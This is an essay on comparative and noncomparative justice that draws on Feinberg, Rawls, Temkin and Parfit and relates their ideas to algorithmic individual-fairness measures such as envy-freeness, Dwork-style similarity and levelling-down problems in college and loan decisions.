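Peters suspects that many people would see a neighbour's better outcome as a ground for complaint in itself, and thinks they are wrong. Peters (1997) had argued that the principle of treating equals equally either provides no independent reason or contradicts itself. Kent Greenawalt, whom Peters quotes, replies that people feel deeply that they shouldn't fare worse than their equals, and that good decision-makers should give this feeling some weight. Peters counts that as one more reason based on consequences. Greenawalt answers that people feel a sense of injustice whether or not they have lost anything else.

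Andy's claim is hard to defend because Emily shouldn't have had the cake either. If she had deserved it, he would have too, and he wouldn't need to mention her. His claim depends entirely on the comparison only when his own case can't support it, as when his neighbour got too much or there isn't enough for everyone who deserves it.

### From unequal treatment to a complaint

In 1974, Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice. Justice is comparative when what someone should get depends on other people's claims, and noncomparative when it depends only on facts about that person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the size of John's fair slice of a pie depends on how many others have a claim to it, unless somebody has already promised him the whole pie.

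The two kinds of justice can conflict. If seven people deserve an honour and a university can honour only three, the four it leaves out have a comparative complaint. If it honours nobody, that complaint disappears, but all seven get less than they deserve.

One reply to the argument is that the university could draw lots. It would then treat all seven the same and luck would decide who gets the honour, so the second premise would be false. This reply is persuasive if treating people the same means giving them the same chance. Those who lose the draw still don't get the honour they deserve, but they can't complain that the university preferred the others to them.

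Noncomparative justice also limits unequal treatment. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) proves this for an auditor with a view of what each person should get. If a bank's decision about every applicant is within ε of the auditor's, and the auditor's decisions for two similar applicants are within δ of each other, the bank's decisions for those two applicants differ by at most

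2ε + δ.

With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 2, two similar applicants' chances can differ by at most 12 points. Similar treatment doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a bank that rejects everyone treats similar people identically, however wrong its decisions are. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual fairness still judges people by generalisations, though it may sound like judging them on their own qualities. A borrower can lose a loan because of how other people with similar files behaved.

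Someone may also mind a neighbour's success without having a complaint. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described envy as hostility towards other people's greater good, even when it takes nothing away from the envious person. He treated resentment as a moral feeling, and held that people who resent having less must be ready to show that unjust institutions or someone's wrongdoing caused the difference. By these definitions, the formal measures detect neither envy nor resentment. A woman who fails the test of local envy-freeness would rather have her neighbour's share, but she may wish the neighbour well and think that nobody has wronged her.

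Rawls's requirement is hard for an employee to meet when her employer keeps pay secret, since she may suspect an injustice long before she can prove one. Rawls also accepted that some envy is excusable. If inequalities are so large that they damage people's self-respect, it may be unreasonable to expect those people not to be envious, and this counts against the institutions that produce such inequalities.

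### How large is the complaint?

In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin treats people as having a complaint when they are worse off than others through no fault of their own. The size of the complaint doesn't depend on how they feel. He considers measuring it by comparing a person with the average, with the best-off person, or with everyone who is better off. He applies these comparisons to whole societies, but they also work for neighbourhoods.

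If a woman has 2 and her neighbours have 3, 4 and 6, she is 2.33 behind their average of 4.33 and 4 behind the best-off neighbour. Her shortfalls against all three are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. The table also applies the measures to the two college applicants with accepted friends.

| Comparison with | The woman with 2 | A | E | Most similar formal notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours' average | 2.33 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fairness perception, local proportionality |
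| The best-off neighbour | 4 | 1 | 1 | local envy-freeness |
| All better-off neighbours | 7 | 2 | 1 | total envy |

The last two measures always give the same result on whether someone has a complaint, because each is zero exactly when no neighbour is better off. They calculate its size differently. A's complaint is twice as large as E's if every accepted friend counts, but no larger if only the best-off one does.

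Temkin thinks that each measure captures part of what people find objectionable about inequality. Adding up everyone's complaints can produce odd results, though, because the total can rise when one person gains and nobody loses. If all seven applicants knew one another and the college accepted only one, the other six would each have a complaint of 1 by the last measure, for a total of 6. If it accepted a second applicant, the other five would each have a complaint of 2, for a total of 10.

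### Why should the link matter?

A has the same qualifications as F, whom the college also accepted, but she doesn't know F. If having the same qualifications and the same decision-maker is enough to justify a complaint, her complaint about F is as justified as her complaint about B.

Those who accept this can say that a friend's success is only evidence of a wrong. If A was wronged, she would have been wronged even if she had no friends, and friendship explains only how she found out. On this view, Andy has the same claim to cake whether or not he can find out about Emily's.

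Others think that a person's standing among her associates is itself at stake. The case of two cats gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as implausible the idea that an owner acts unjustly by giving treats to only one of her two cats, even if the cats are alike. A child in Andy's position, however, may take the difference as a sign of what his parents think of him. Some philosophers therefore limit comparative justice to people in a particular relationship, such as taking part in a cooperative venture for mutual advantage (Rawls) or living under the same state's coercive laws (Thomas Nagel). Equality may also be valuable as a means. The encyclopedia's article on egalitarianism gives the example of someone who values it because it encourages solidarity and community.

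The two views lead to different judgements about separation between groups. Rawls expected people to compare themselves mostly with members of their own associations, which would divide society into groups that don't compare themselves with one another and make inequality less painful. This division is a benefit if what matters is standing among associates, but a concern if neighbours matter only as evidence, because people will find it harder to discover that another group is doing better.

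The evidence view seems more convincing for colleges, banks and large employers, which owe people equal consideration whether or not those people know each other. The relationships that Rawls and Nagel describe include millions of strangers, so they don't support using friendship as the relevant link. The standing view is stronger in families and small teams, where a decision about who gets what can also express how much each person counts.

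### Making everyone worse off

A college that rejects all seven applicants passes every test that compares neighbours, as the equality proof shows. Derek Parfit raised the general problem, known as the levelling-down objection, in the lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect even though it would help nobody, which many people find absurd.

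Temkin accepts the conclusion but denies that it is absurd. He thinks the change would be better in one respect but far worse overall, and he rejects the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Parfit's alternative is to give priority to people who are badly off in absolute terms. This avoids the objection, but a person's claim then no longer depends on what their neighbours, or anyone else, have.

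Another reply is that the complaint is about how someone acted, not how equal the result is. Parfit agreed that this view can avoid the objection. If the college wronged A by preferring B for no good reason, taking away B's place wouldn't undo the wrong.

The law has sometimes accepted levelling down and sometimes prohibited it. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. But the Equal Pay Act prohibits an employer who has been paying men and women unequally from complying by cutting anyone's wage.

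A measure of unfairness can even make levelling down seem the best solution. Ben-David and colleagues propose one score that measures the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make a rule fair. If the seven applicants are all alike, the college could accept the other four or reject the three it accepted. Rejecting three takes fewer changes, so it determines the score. They also give a more extreme example, in which a rule accepts one person out of a large group of similar people. Reversing that decision removes everyone's evidence of unfairness, but it makes the accepted person worse off without helping anyone else.

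### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher uses universal rejection to argue that treating similar people similarly isn't sufficient for fairness. Another of Fleisher's examples is software that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Suppose it meets the individual fairness condition, and its makers then raise everyone's score by 20 points for no reason. Two similar defendants with scores of 30 and 35 now have 50 and 55. Their scores are still 5 points apart, so the software still meets the condition, but both defendants can complain that it makes them look more dangerous than they are.

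One could reply that these decisions are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher thinks a capable student whom the college rejected along with everyone else could rightly call the rejection unfair. On many accounts, fairness requires decision-makers to be able to justify their treatment of each person. A narrower definition would also be less useful, because clearly wrong decisions would count as fair.

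Similar treatment may not always be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's argument that a strict version of the principle would forbid sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age, which separates teenagers born a day apart. Fleisher still regards clear violations as evidence of unfairness and recommends using individual fairness together with comparisons between groups.

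Ben-David and colleagues define fairness narrowly, requiring any measure of it to compare people. A decision about someone who is the only person in the data can therefore be wrong but not unfair. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, her success suggests that the university made a mistake. Her claim of unfairness is much stronger if the university also accepted her friend from the same school, who had lower grades and test scores. The disagreement with Fleisher is partly about words, because Ben-David and colleagues can still condemn rejecting everyone as a failure of noncomparative justice.

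They also require a measure of individual fairness to have a direction, meaning it identifies who has been mistreated. If A and B are alike and only B gets in, the condition of Dwork and colleagues treats the difference as a fault but doesn't show which of them has the complaint. The consistency score even rates the accepted applicants as less consistently treated than the rejected ones.

Finally, they require finite evidence, meaning that whenever a rule is unfair, the decisions about some finite group of people must be enough to prove it, whatever is decided about everyone else. Two people are enough to prove a violation of Dwork and colleagues' condition. Demographic parity fails this requirement. If a college accepts two of three applicants from one group and one of four from another, accepting five new applicants from the second group would bring both rates to two-thirds, so the first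 seven decisions don't prove that the rule is unfair.

Proving that a decision is unfair sometimes requires comparing more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that when a higher value on any feature makes an applicant stronger, anyone whose features lie between those of accepted applicants should also be accepted. Under this rule, a college that accepts one applicant with marks of 60 and an interview score of 90, and another with 90 and 60, can't reject a third with 75 and 75. With two features, four people are always enough to prove a violation, and with d features, d + 2 people are enough.

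The same requirement separates the tests that compare neighbours. The woman with 2 has a neighbour with 6, so she has a complaint under local envy-freeness no matter who else joins the network. Her complaint that she has less than her neighbours' average can disappear when others join. If she makes four new friends who have nothing, that average falls from 4.33 to 1.86 and her outcome passes the test, although she and her old friends have what they had before.
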